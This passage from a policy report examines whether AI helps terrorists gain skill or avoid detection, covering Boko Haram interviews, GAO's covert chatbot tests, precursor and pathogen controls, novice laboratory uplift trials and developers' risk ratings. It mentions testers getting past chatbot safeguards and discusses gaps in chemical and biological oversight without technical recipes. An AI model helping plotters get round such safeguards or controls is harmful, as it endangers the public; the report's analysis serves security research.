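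Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and she does not claim that it enabled any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. She thinks AI may currently help such groups only with planning attacks and troubleshooting (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Her evidence is what former members remember and chose to tell. If the group's explosives became more powerful after it started using AI, better materials or more practice could also have contributed. The interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), and Juelich does not assess whether the same workarounds would defeat the latest safeguards.

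The interviews suggest that AI gave these factions new reasons for human contact rather than replacing it. Trainers had to travel, someone had to supply laptops, and contacts outside Nigeria helped with accounts and payments. An intelligence agency might find any of these preparatory traces. Boko Haram is also an armed insurgency with its own camps, so it has less to fear from a shopkeeper or relative reporting a member than a lone plotter in Montreal does. Juelich's study is therefore mostly evidence for GovAI's first channel, greater skill. A person planning an attack alone in a European city has more to gain from the second channel.

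#### Covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), an auditing agency that works for Congress, covertly asked four leading chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) for help planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that in less than 12 hours each chatbot produced information that could help an attacker. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible. The information was not new, but the chatbots combined it into workable plans within hours, and GAO would have expected that to take weeks or months.

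Every platform's safeguards refused a request, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but GAO's staff got round them with common techniques. Other tests had similar results. In a Tech Against Terrorism test cited by the ICCT researchers, about a third of 27 models gave responses that the testers judged helpful to terrorists. As early as the summer of 2023, a study by Weimann and colleagues, cited by Kempkey and colleagues, found that five platforms gave relevant answers to 30% of prompts about attack planning.

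GAO wanted to know whether the platforms would produce such plans at all. Measuring uplift would require comparing their users with people of similar ability who had only a search engine and the same amount of time. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its staff also had no need to hide from the police, buy anything or carry out the plan.

Most of the weeks or months that AI saves a plotter would have been spent reading and comparing sources, so the plot becomes only slightly harder to detect unless the plotter would also have asked other people. However, GAO's questions triggered safeguards on all four platforms, which a library book would not have done. A refusal or a suspended account means that a company's system has flagged something, but the police will learn of it only if the company reports it to them.

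### The sceptical case and the replies to it

In May 2026, three security researchers at Coventry University argued that analysts often overstate the danger of terrorists using generative AI. They start from the idea of an affordance, which is what a tool allows a particular user to do. An impressive tool may be of little use to a terrorist, so they ask what AI can do for terrorists, how easily terrorists can get it and what effect it has in practice.

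The researchers accept that AI makes propaganda and research on targets faster and cheaper. But terrorists have been able to research targets from a laptop for years, so they see a gain in efficiency and no new ability. Access is easy in most places, though they point out that only 13% of people in Chad were online in 2025. Large amounts of AI-written propaganda have to compete for attention with everything else AI produces, and people resist persuasion more than alarmed commentators assume.

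They base their argument about weapons on history. Terrorists do innovate, but usually by finding new uses for cheap and familiar things, and rarely at the frontiers of science. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical and biological research in the 1990s and early 2000s and has yet to show a serious capability. Governments later worried about terrorist cyberattacks, but nobody has confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, attackers turned to knives and vehicles. The researchers also warn that time and money spent on imagined AI attacks cannot go to other counter-terrorism work, and that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

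CSIS takes a similar view of attack planning, which it expects AI to change gradually rather than transform. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience and poor logistics, which AI cannot eliminate. CSIS still expects AI to make less capable plotters modestly more competent, and argues that this matters where lone attackers are already a significant risk. Klempner is more worried, and reports that people who work to prevent extremism see AI beginning to give would-be attackers the expertise they lack.

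Juelich disagrees with the sceptics about how far terrorists have adopted AI. She told the Washington Examiner that adoption had been "faster, more extensive, and more systematic" than she had expected. Boko Haram's factions show why national figures for internet access may be a poor guide to adoption, since an organisation can give a few specialists laptops and let everyone else send them questions. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert interviewed in the same article, agrees that terrorists use AI for practical help more than for futuristic weapons. She sees this as a reason to act, because such help removes obstacles that have complicated past attacks.

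The Coventry researchers deny that AI has transformed terrorism, and Juelich's study does not claim that it has, so their positions are closer than they look. But her interviews weaken the belief that jihadists still make only limited use of AI, mostly for propaganda. A gap in the research also partly explains the Coventry researchers' lack of evidence. They cite a systematic review of 28 studies on terrorism and AI, only one of which discussed, in passing, the benefit to terrorists of easier access to information. If hardly anyone has looked, the absence of findings is weak evidence that nothing is happening.

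The sceptical case mostly addresses GovAI's first channel. Even if AI gives terrorists no new weapons, it could still make them harder to catch. Their preference for simple weapons makes skill less important relative to detection. Suppose 90% of undetected attacks already succeed because the method is simple. With 80% detection, 18 of 100 plots succeed. Perfect skill would raise this only to 20, while a fall in detection to 70% would raise it to 27.

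However, the same preference limits how much AI can reduce detection, because simple attacks rarely need a mentor. The second channel probably matters most for plots complicated enough to need advice but simple enough for one person to carry out once advised. Zazi's plot came close to this, although he had accomplices. The available studies don't show what share of plots fit this description.

### What plotters still have to do in view of others

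A plotter with a good chatbot may still tell people, scout the target and get a weapon. Young attackers who want an audience seem the most likely to talk. About a third of the 486 people EU countries arrested on suspicion of terrorist links in 2025 were under 18, according to Cook. Many teenagers live with parents and go to school, so relatives, teachers and classmates can notice changes. Cook also reports that in June and July 2026, investigators from nine European countries found about 4,340 web addresses linked to "The COM", an online community associated with violence for its own sake.

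Talk about an attack helps only if a listener takes it seriously and reports it in time. Members of a group that admires violence may encourage the speaker instead, and a manifesto that appears minutes before an attack gives the police almost no time to act. Many people say violent things online without meaning them, so wider monitoring brings more false alarms. Classmates and relatives are better able to judge whether the talk is serious because they know what is normal for the person. This may be one reason why the advice of Strom and colleagues to maintain good relations with local communities is still sound. Parents are more likely to call the police with a worry if they expect the call to be treated fairly.

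Reconnaissance is changing more. Plotters could already study maps, photographs and official websites from home, and AI can sort through such material faster. That may reduce the number of visits to a target, giving guards fewer chances to notice someone. But online information can be out of date or wrong, and chatbots make errors too, so a careful plotter still has reason to visit. GAO's staff used surveillance, among other methods, to check whether the chatbots' plans would work. A visit may also attract less attention than it once did, because smart glasses are less conspicuous than a camera. Broekaret and Clarke describe how the attacker in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 used smart glasses for reconnaissance before the attack.

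Getting a weapon remains the step that AI changes least. Kempkey and colleagues note that AI agents currently cannot, on their own, get past screening of chemical purchases, overcome robust physical security or place a device inside a secured building. They expect the gap between planning and action to narrow if agents gain access to purchasing platforms and robots. For now, a plotter who wants rifles or explosives has to get them from somewhere, and may meet a seller like the serviceman Moutaux approached.

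How likely acquiring a weapon is to expose a plot depends on the weapon. Buying an illegal firearm requires contact with people who may inform on the buyer. Shops and suppliers that sell chemical precursors can report suspicious orders. But an attacker who buys a kitchen knife or hires a van looks like any other customer, so detecting the plot depends mostly on the people he talks to and those who see him near the target.

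## Chemical weapons, explosives and the purchase of precursors

Anyone who wants to make a chemical weapon or a homemade bomb needs materials, which a chatbot cannot supply. Most controls therefore apply to chemicals and the people who buy them. Factories, exporters, warehouses and shops handle the chemicals at different stages and answer to different authorities.

### Who watches chemicals on the way to a buyer

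The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and nearly every country has joined it. It sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents and close precursors with almost no peaceful use, Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Companies that make or use these chemicals on a significant scale report to their government, which sends a declaration each year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors visit some of the declared sites and check them against the declarations.

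The Convention's ban extends beyond the scheduled chemicals to any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon. Its inspectors visit industrial sites, so they are well placed to notice a government diverting production but would not come across someone mixing chemicals in a garage. The Convention requires each member state to outlaw such private weapon-making and leaves national police to catch the people who do it.

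Exporters may need a licence to send a chemical abroad. An official then sees the seller, the buyer and the stated use, and can refuse the application. About forty countries coordinate their export control lists through the Australia Group, an informal body formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Licensing officers see little of what happens after delivery and nothing of domestic sales.

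In the United States, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) regulated chemical storage. From 2007, sites holding enough of any of about 300 listed chemicals had to tell the Department of Homeland Security. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, then decided which sites were high-risk and needed a security plan. About 3,200 sites did, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program*. CISA could inspect these sites, which had to vet prospective employees for links to terrorism, as Kinnard and Santana reported for the Associated Press.

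CFATS expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate (Axios, 2023). After it expired, CISA could no longer require sites to report their chemicals, inspect the sites or enforce their security plans, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes*. It continued to offer voluntary advice. Industry associations lobbied to restore the programme, and a member of the House proposed renewing it through the annual defence bill, according to the trade publisher 3E. Congress had not renewed the programme by May 2025, when a bomb exploded in Palm Springs, California.

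European law also regulates the sale itself. The EU's main instrument against homemade explosives, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), has applied since February 2021. Members of the public generally may not buy or hold the more dangerous precursors unless their country has a licensing scheme and gives them a licence. Before selling a restricted product, the seller must check a private customer's licence and identity, or ask a business customer what it does and how it will use the product. A second group of chemicals stays on open sale, but sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases from either group within 24 hours to a national contact point, usually the police.

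Member states apply these rules differently. France, Italy and Poland ban private purchases, while Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden license some of them, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025). Germany has a separate police contact for each of its 16 states. The United Kingdom's Poisons Act sets up a similar system, in which the Home Office issues licences and sellers report suspicious purchases, losses and thefts.

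| Control | Who sees what | What it leaves unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Governments and OPCW inspectors see declared industrial activity | Individuals and small purchases |
| Export licences | Officials see the exporter, the foreign buyer and the stated use | Domestic sales, and use after delivery |
| CFATS, until July 2023 | CISA saw which sites held listed chemicals and how they guarded them | Most retail customers |
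| EU and UK precursor laws | Sellers see the customer; the police see what sellers report | Sales that no seller finds suspicious |

The United States has no general federal licence for private buyers of explosive precursors. In a 2018 study for the government, a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine compared bans, licences and purchase records, and recommended concentrating on retail sales, especially online. In Europe the weak point is the seller's judgement. Staff know only their own shop's sales, and if none of them finds a purchase odd, the police never hear of it. Businesses may also buy products that the public may not, so the controls depend heavily on whether sellers can recognise a genuine business.

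### Which parts of the work AI changes

AI helps most with the early work of finding information, comparing methods, planning and working out why something failed. The European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), the EU's current counter-terrorism agenda, lists AI-written attack manuals among the ways terrorists already misuse AI. AI troubleshooting can take the place of a helpful chemist, so it affects both of GovAI's channels, skill and visibility.

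Obtaining the material, handling it without injury and making it work remain physical tasks. The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, trained chemists and its own factory when it released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. It had still struggled with production, and people living near the factory had complained of strange smells the previous summer. Police later found chemical residues in the soil there and were planning a raid for 22 March, but the group attacked on 20 March. The traces were clear enough and began more than half a year before the attack, but the police reacted too slowly.

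Better advice would not have hidden those fumes, but it might have reduced them by preventing some failed attempts. AI can therefore weaken the traces of physical work through advice alone. Experts also worry that AI might suggest substitute materials or design toxic molecules that are not on any control list, which would make such lists less useful.

### The records left by the Palm Springs bombing

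On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him, injured several people and destroyed the building. In June prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying an explosive precursor to Bartkus. Park shared Bartkus's belief that people should not be born without their consent. He died in custody later that month, so the allegations were never tested in court. Most of the dates below come from the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. The purchase dates come from OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025), and the information about the videos comes from ABC News' *Palm Springs bombing suspect appears to have posted bomb tests on YouTube*.

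| When | What happened | Who could have had a record |
|---|---|---|
| At least six years before, onwards | An account apparently run by Bartkus posts videos of homemade explosives | YouTube and its viewers |
| October 2022 to May 2025 | Park buys the precursor online in several transactions | Sellers and payment firms |
| January 2025 | Park ships packages of it to Bartkus | The carrier |
| 22 January | Bartkus asks an AI chat application about making powerful explosions | The AI company |
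| 25 January to 8 February | Park stays with Bartkus, and they run "experiments" in a garage | Possibly neighbours |
| Days before the attack | Park pays for another shipment to Bartkus | The seller and the carrier |

The questions to the chatbot came 115 days before the bombing, and the first purchase more than two and a half years before it. That is a long lead time compared with the other cases in this report. But the Justice Department's account mentions no warning from a seller, a carrier or an AI company before the attack. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that investigators worked out Park's role after searching his home following the bombing. By then he had flown to Europe, where Polish authorities detained him on 30 May.

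Each of these records was ambiguous alone. The precursor has ordinary uses, plenty of people post videos of explosions, and many people use the chatbot out of curiosity. Together the records would have been alarming, but they were spread across several companies and two people. Under European rules, a seller might have asked Park for a licence or reported the purchases, though we can't know whether that would have stopped him.

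The case is weak evidence for AI uplift. If the videos are his, Bartkus had experimented with explosives for years before he used the chatbot. Park had been buying the precursor since 2022. AI did not replace Park, who supplied the material and helped Bartkus work with it for two weeks. A plotter with the same chatbot but without Park's help would have had to buy the precursor himself.

### How far purchase controls expose plots

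After the EU's first precursor regulation took effect in 2014, attackers used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London in 2017 and Lyon in 2019. The European Commission concluded after the Paris and Brussels attacks that precursors "remained too easily available", according to its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018). An earlier Commission report, summarised by the European Parliament, had recommended better reporting of suspicious sales, sharing information across borders and extending the rules to professional users. The EU adopted the 2019 regulation in response.

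The attacks show that the first regulation could fail, but nobody can count the people who gave up because they couldn't buy what they needed. General terrorism figures don't help, because they include attacks without explosives and vary so much that they would hide any effect of the 2019 regulation. The European Commission's *ProtectEU* gives 57 terrorist incidents in the EU in 2019, 120 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The Commission set up a programme in 2020 to monitor the 2019 regulation's results, held a public consultation on the regulation in 2025 and was still reviewing it in February 2026.

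Counts of suspicious-transaction reports are hard to interpret. They can rise because more plotters are trying to buy precursors, because sellers are better trained, or because nervous sellers report harmless purchases too. A more useful figure would be the share of reports that uncover a real plot, which depends heavily on how common plotters are among buyers.

Suppose that one in 100,000 purchases of some product is for a bomb, and that sellers report half of such purchases and one in 1,000 of the innocent ones. These numbers are invented and generous to the sellers. For every 100,000 purchases, the police can expect about 100 reports of innocent customers and half a report of a plotter, so about one report in 200 is real. If a ban on private sales cuts the number of purchase attempts to 1,000, including the plotter's, and sellers report at the same rates, the police can expect about one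 false report and half a real one, so about one report in three is real.

Restricting sales can help even if it doesn't keep the product out of reach, because once ordinary customers have switched to something else, the few who still ask for it stand out. The restriction inconveniences the other 99,000 customers, most of whom wanted to clean a pool or feed a lawn. The benefit also depends on the plotter still going to a shop that follows the rules.

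### What happened when the United States cut off a drug precursor

Drug markets provide better evidence than bombings because drug use is common enough to measure month by month. In mid-1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down major suppliers of the chemicals that illegal laboratories used to make methamphetamine. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) used this sudden change as a natural experiment, comparing what happened before and after it.

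The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, and admissions for treatment fell by 35%. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Hospital admissions for cocaine and heroin did not change. A general change in drug use or policing would probably have affected those admissions too, so this suggests that the supply cut caused the fall and that few users switched to those drugs. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

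The effect was temporary. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reports that the price rise lasted four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests were back near their old levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia attributed the initial success to "a highly concentrated input supply market", and doubted that the authorities could repeat it with drugs whose supply is less centralised. The suppliers were a chokepoint because there were few of them, and they stopped being one when producers found other sources.

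Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 such interventions in five countries and judged 14 effective. Their results support the point about concentration. Both closures of a rogue company worked (the other was in Mexico in 2007), as did five of the ten controls on wholesale trade, but only seven of the 25 on retail sales did. The Mexican closure was followed by a 56% fall in methamphetamine treatment admissions there and a 48% fall in Texas.

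The score of 14 may somewhat overstate the controls' success. The review counts the 1995 closure and a federal law of the same year as separate successes, but the studies found that Californian hospital admissions fell by about half after each, and they were probably measuring much of the same fall. Three-quarters of the studies come from the United States, none covers fentanyl, and the newest intervention dates from 2010. The most durable result came from a US control on a cocaine-processing chemical, whose effects had hardly faded after seven years, so Giommoni and colleagues want researchers to look for the same result in other countries that import cocaine.

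### Where buyers go when a supplier closes

The retail controls led to displacement. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, studied US state laws that restricted the sale of medicines from which people could make methamphetamine. The laws reduced the number of laboratories in a state by 36%, but the drug's price and consumption didn't change because Mexican producers made up the difference. The number of laboratories alone was therefore a misleading measure of the laws' success. A later study that Giommoni and colleagues describe estimates that the controls more than doubled the cost of making the drug in the United States, and that imports cancelled between 62% and 83% of the effect on its price.

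The same thing happened in the Czech Republic, which restricted sales of precursors in 2009. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no reduction in arrests or poisonings. It suggests that organised groups took over and bought the chemicals in neighbouring countries with looser rules. *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (National Security Data and Policy Institute, 2026) found that the volume of drug-precursor shipments to Mexico has stayed broadly stable since 2020, while the routes, firms and types of chemical have changed. The EU is now considering a single drug-precursor law for trade inside and outside its borders.

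Displacement is less common in crime generally than these examples suggest. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, such as better lighting, locks and cameras. They found displacement in 26% of their observations and a fall in nearby crime in 27%. When crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the reduction. Drug producers may be unusually good at adapting because they earn money from making drugs every week.

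A lone bomber would find it harder than a drug cartel to find a second supplier, because he has few contacts, often little money and no business to keep going. A temporary shortage may also do more good. Eighteen months is about twice as long as the average plot in Kaplan's data, and some plotters would lose interest or get caught in the meantime. But a bomber needs to buy only once, so a control that stops nine sales in ten, which is enough to make a drug scarce, can still let through the one sale he needs for an attack.

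Plotters can also switch to a knife or a van, which researchers would count as displacement. The switch makes the purchase harder to spot, but it may still save lives if the bomb would have killed more people.

AI could make displacement easier, since finding another supplier or method is partly a search for information. This matters less where every supplier applies the same checks, which is a reason to apply them across borders. If AI does make displacement easier, shortages today may be shorter than the recovery times from the 1990s suggest.

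### Customer checks by laboratories

A newer proposal concerns laboratories that work for outside customers. Contract laboratories make or test substances to order, and automated laboratories, sometimes called cloud laboratories, let customers run experiments on robotic equipment over the internet. Both can do the physical work that a chatbot can't. *Autonomous Chemical Research with Large Language Models* (Boiko et al., 2023) describes a language model that was connected to laboratory equipment and planned and carried out harmless reactions with little human help. If a plotter could hand over the making and testing in the same way, the fumes, injuries and failed attempts would happen at the laboratory or not at all.

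Under the proposal, these laboratories would check who a customer is and whether their organisation exists, ask what the work is for, compare orders with lists of dangerous substances, and keep records. They would refuse or report suspicious orders, as some suppliers of made-to-order DNA already do and as banks do with payments. The checks would have to rest on evidence from outside the conversation with the customer, such as a registered address or a known institution, because a language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any order.

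These laboratories have several qualities of a good chokepoint. There are far fewer of them than shops selling precursors, their staff understand chemistry, and an order usually takes long enough to allow for a second look. But plotters can work without one, as Bartkus and Park did in a garage. Laboratory checks would therefore add little for simple explosives. They make more sense for chemical weapons, which are difficult enough to make that a plotter has reason to want professional help.

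The evidence for the idea is so far indirect. The 1995 case suggests that checks at a few suppliers can have a large effect, and the Czech case suggests that customers will look for a country without such checks. Researchers could test the idea directly by placing suspicious but harmless orders with a sample of laboratories, much as GAO's staff did with chatbots, and counting how many ask questions, refuse, or report the order to anyone.

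## Biological weapons and the traces of learning and laboratory work

Controls on purchases are less useful in biology than in chemistry, because someone with a tiny sample of a living organism can grow more of it. Skill is harder to obtain. People who have tried to make biological weapons have recruited scientists, asked culture collections (libraries of microbes that supply researchers) for samples, rented or equipped laboratories, and run failed trials. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) lists similar signs that intelligence services have traditionally watched for: unusual purchases, movements of trained people, suspicious laboratory activity and attempts to get sensitive equipment.

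AI may now teach some of the skill in private. How much this harms detection depends on how often these traces exposed anyone before.

### Three cases from before AI

Aum Shinrikyo spent about five years trying to make biological weapons before its 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway. It recruited science graduates and built laboratories. In 1992 its leader took followers to Zaire, supposedly on a medical mission, to look for the Ebola virus. Members released what they hoped was botulinum toxin around Tokyo in 1990, and anthrax bacteria in 1993. Neither release is known to have made anyone ill.

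The 1993 release left the clearest traces. It came from the group's own building in eastern Tokyo, and neighbours complained repeatedly about the smell. The group refused to let health officials inspect the building. The officials were investigating a nuisance and had no reason to look for a weapon. They took samples outside, found no obvious danger to health and stored some fluid from an outer wall. Scientists did not test the fluid until 1999, when they found anthrax bacteria of a type used in animal vaccines.

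In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American laboratory technician with links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection in Maryland. He used the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. An employee became suspicious when he called to ask why the vials were late, and the collection alerted the authorities. The police found the vials unopened in his car. Owning them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged Harris with fraud over the order, and he was sentenced to probation. He said he was doing defensive research, and nobody has shown that he planned an attack.

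Congress responded in 1996 by ordering controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens. Under rules that took effect in 1997, laboratories that sent or received a listed organism or toxin had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and document each transfer. A supplier could then check a customer's registration instead of trusting a letterhead. But a laboratory could keep dangerous organisms it already held without registering, as long as it did not ship them.

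In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory in Maryland, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI is right, Ivins did not need to recruit anyone, order a sample or rent a laboratory. He did leave traces. Door records showed unusually long evenings in the laboratory in the weeks before the letters, and he had written to a colleague about his poor mental health. But working late is not suspicious in itself for a scientist, and investigators went through the records only after the attacks.

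In 2001 and 2002 Congress extended the rules to cover possession as well as transfers and required background checks on people with access. The list now has 63 entries, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*.

Oversight was therefore patchy long before chatbots. Of the three cases, only Harris's order led to action before any harm, and that depended on an employee who thought he sounded suspicious. Three famous cases are not a representative sample, and they exclude plotters who gave up early. Still, losing a trace matters little if nobody would have recognised it. If AI had helped Aum avoid some of its failures, health officials in Tokyo might have received fewer complaints, but they had not recognised those complaints as a warning.

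### Tacit knowledge and the need for other people

Aum failed despite having money and scientists, and many researchers think this was partly because it lacked tacit knowledge. This is skill that people learn by practice and from one another, because written instructions can't fully convey it. A protocol may tell a beginner to check that a sample looks healthy, but the beginner has to learn what healthy looks like. An experienced colleague can look at the sample and tell them.

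Learning this way exposes a plotter because he has to take a course, work in a laboratory or recruit someone who has done so. Teachers and colleagues get to know him, see what he works on and may wonder why he is asking questions.

The number of people needed to develop biological weapons was falling before AI. CSIS puts the staff of the American biological weapons programme in the Second World War at around 4,500 and the Japanese programme's at roughly 3,000. Aum had fewer than two dozen technical members and a budget in the millions of dollars. In 2017 two Canadian scientists recreated horsepox, an extinct virus, for about $100,000, using DNA ordered from a company. However, they already had the training, which they had acquired openly.

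### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can replace some of this learning. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The experimenters randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI, but no instruction in the work itself, and they could not ask other people for help. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

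The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference well within chance. On one basic task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, and got further at nearly every intermediate step.

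Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Before the result was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives their median predictions.

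| | Complete the core tasks with internet only | Complete them with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although they knew the work best. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial showed AI increasing success from 5% to 25%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would therefore only roughly double their original estimate of 0.3%, presumably because a plotter has other obstacles to overcome.

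The trial provides little evidence about detection because the experimenters supplied the laboratory and the materials, so no seller, landlord or neighbour had a chance to notice anything. The trial also did not compare AI with a human mentor, since neither group had one. Researchers would need a third group with a mentor to find out whether AI can replace one.

More than half of the group without AI mastered the basic task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without personal instruction. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. These results suggest that some plotters may already have been able to avoid teachers by watching videos.

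A plotter who needs fewer attempts could be harder to detect, even if he is no more likely to succeed. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of attracting attention, through a smell, an accident or a repeat order. Ten failures would then expose 40% of plotters, and six would expose 26%. But the AI group also started more tasks and requested materials sooner, without choosing the right materials more often. Outside the trial, suppliers might have seen those orders. If chatbots encourage more people to begin laboratory work, suppliers may have more plotters to notice, even if each makes fewer mistakes.

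### Tests of answers and plans

AI helps much more when the work stays on a screen. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compares how models and people with PhDs answer open-ended biology questions. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), models overtook these experts in early 2024 and later scored up to 60% higher. On questions about why an experiment went wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who averaged 44%. Since mid-2025, models have also beaten experts at diagnosing problems from pictures. This skill is closer to tacit knowledge, because beginners used to learn to judge a sample by eye from someone beside them.

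Novices benefit from these abilities too. In AISI's tests, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it on eight sets of computer-based problems. Experts also attempted four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

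AISI adds, without giving figures, that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had AI, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for a link between heavier AI use and success in the one task with enough successes to analyse, and did not find one.

Writing a plan for a whole attack requires more than answering questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in which 527 non-experts planned imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a search engine and others had an unreleased AI model. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI. The model made a material difference only to the radiological plans, not to the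 biological, chemical or nuclear ones. Technical and operational experts separately estimated the chance that the AI-assisted biological plans would deliver a weapon, and the lowest average estimate was 7%. An earlier, smaller RAND study of biological attack plans, which used models from the summer of 2023, also found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI.

Gupta and colleagues also asked experts in terrorism and policing how likely the security forces were to stop the plotter at each stage. These estimates come closer to measuring detection than anything else in these studies, although they concern plans that nobody carried out. The study counted a difference as material only if, for both new and revised plans, it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale. That rule could hide an important effect. Suppose a plan has five stages, each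 with a 20% chance of discovery, and AI lowers each chance to 15%. The difference at each stage would be too small to count as material, but the plotter's chance of getting through all five undetected would rise from 33% to 44%.

### What the developers conclude

AI companies now treat their strongest models as potentially dangerous in biology. In 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High," a level meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could provide such help. OpenAI gave the same rating to the versions of GPT-5.6 it released in August 2026.

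A model crosses the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed only the lower threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, released in September, reaches the same conclusion, again with some uncertainty.

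The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. None of the experts rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. For detection, filling gaps may matter more than matching a top specialist, because a plotter who lacks knowledge in one area would otherwise have to find a colleague who has it.

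In another Anthropic test, five biologists with PhDs, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the teams included experts in plant disease and three had only generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the AI model. The test suggests that a trained biologist might need to recruit fewer specialists, but it doesn't show that a novice could do without them, because it covered only planning, by five teams of highly trained people.

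The model also made mistakes, including figures that were wrong by a factor of ten and others that were guesses. Testers who knew how to challenge it tended to catch these errors, while others carried them into their later work. A novice may therefore still want an expert to check the chatbot's answers, and approaching an expert for this carries much the same risk of exposure as asking one for advice.

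Companies are judging their own products here. In an outside review of Anthropic's September decision, MCNAIR recommends independent risk assessments and larger tests with human participants.

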